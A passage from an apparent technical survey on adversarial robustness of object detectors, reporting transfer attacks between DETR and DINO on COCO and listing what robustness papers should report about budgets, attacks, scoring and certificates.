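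Transfer is also much more effective when the surrogate is more similar to the target, so an attacker who can guess the type of detector may not need its parameters. When DETR and DINO both used ResNet-50 backbones, perturbations computed on DETR lowered DINO's average precision on COCO from 49.2 to 12.2, and perturbations computed on DINO lowered DETR's from 42.1 to 12.4.

### What a paper needs to report

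For others to compare its results, a paper on a robust detector should state:

- The allowed changes: the norm, the budget, the pixel scale, and whether ε limits the whole perturbation or each step. The measured L∞ and L2 sizes of the final perturbations would expose most mistakes. For patches, the equivalent facts are the share of the image covered, the shape, and whether the patch may lie on the object.
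- The image size at which the budget applies, and any resizing, rounding or compression between the attack and the detector.
- The attack: its loss, number of steps, step size and random restarts, and whether its gradient passes through every part of the defence.
- The model used to compute the attack. A white-box test needs new perturbations for each defended detector, computed after its training has finished.
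- The scoring: the dataset and number of test images, the version of AP, the IoU and confidence thresholds, and how invalid outputs count.
- The clean score and the undefended detector's score under the same attack, preferably at several budgets, so that readers can see when a test is too weak or has already reduced AP to nearly zero.
- For a certificate, the exact event it rules out, and its confidence level if it relies on sampling. A guarantee that some box touches the object differs from one that the box has an IoU of 0.5.
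- The code and trained weights, so that someone else can try a stronger attack or a different norm.
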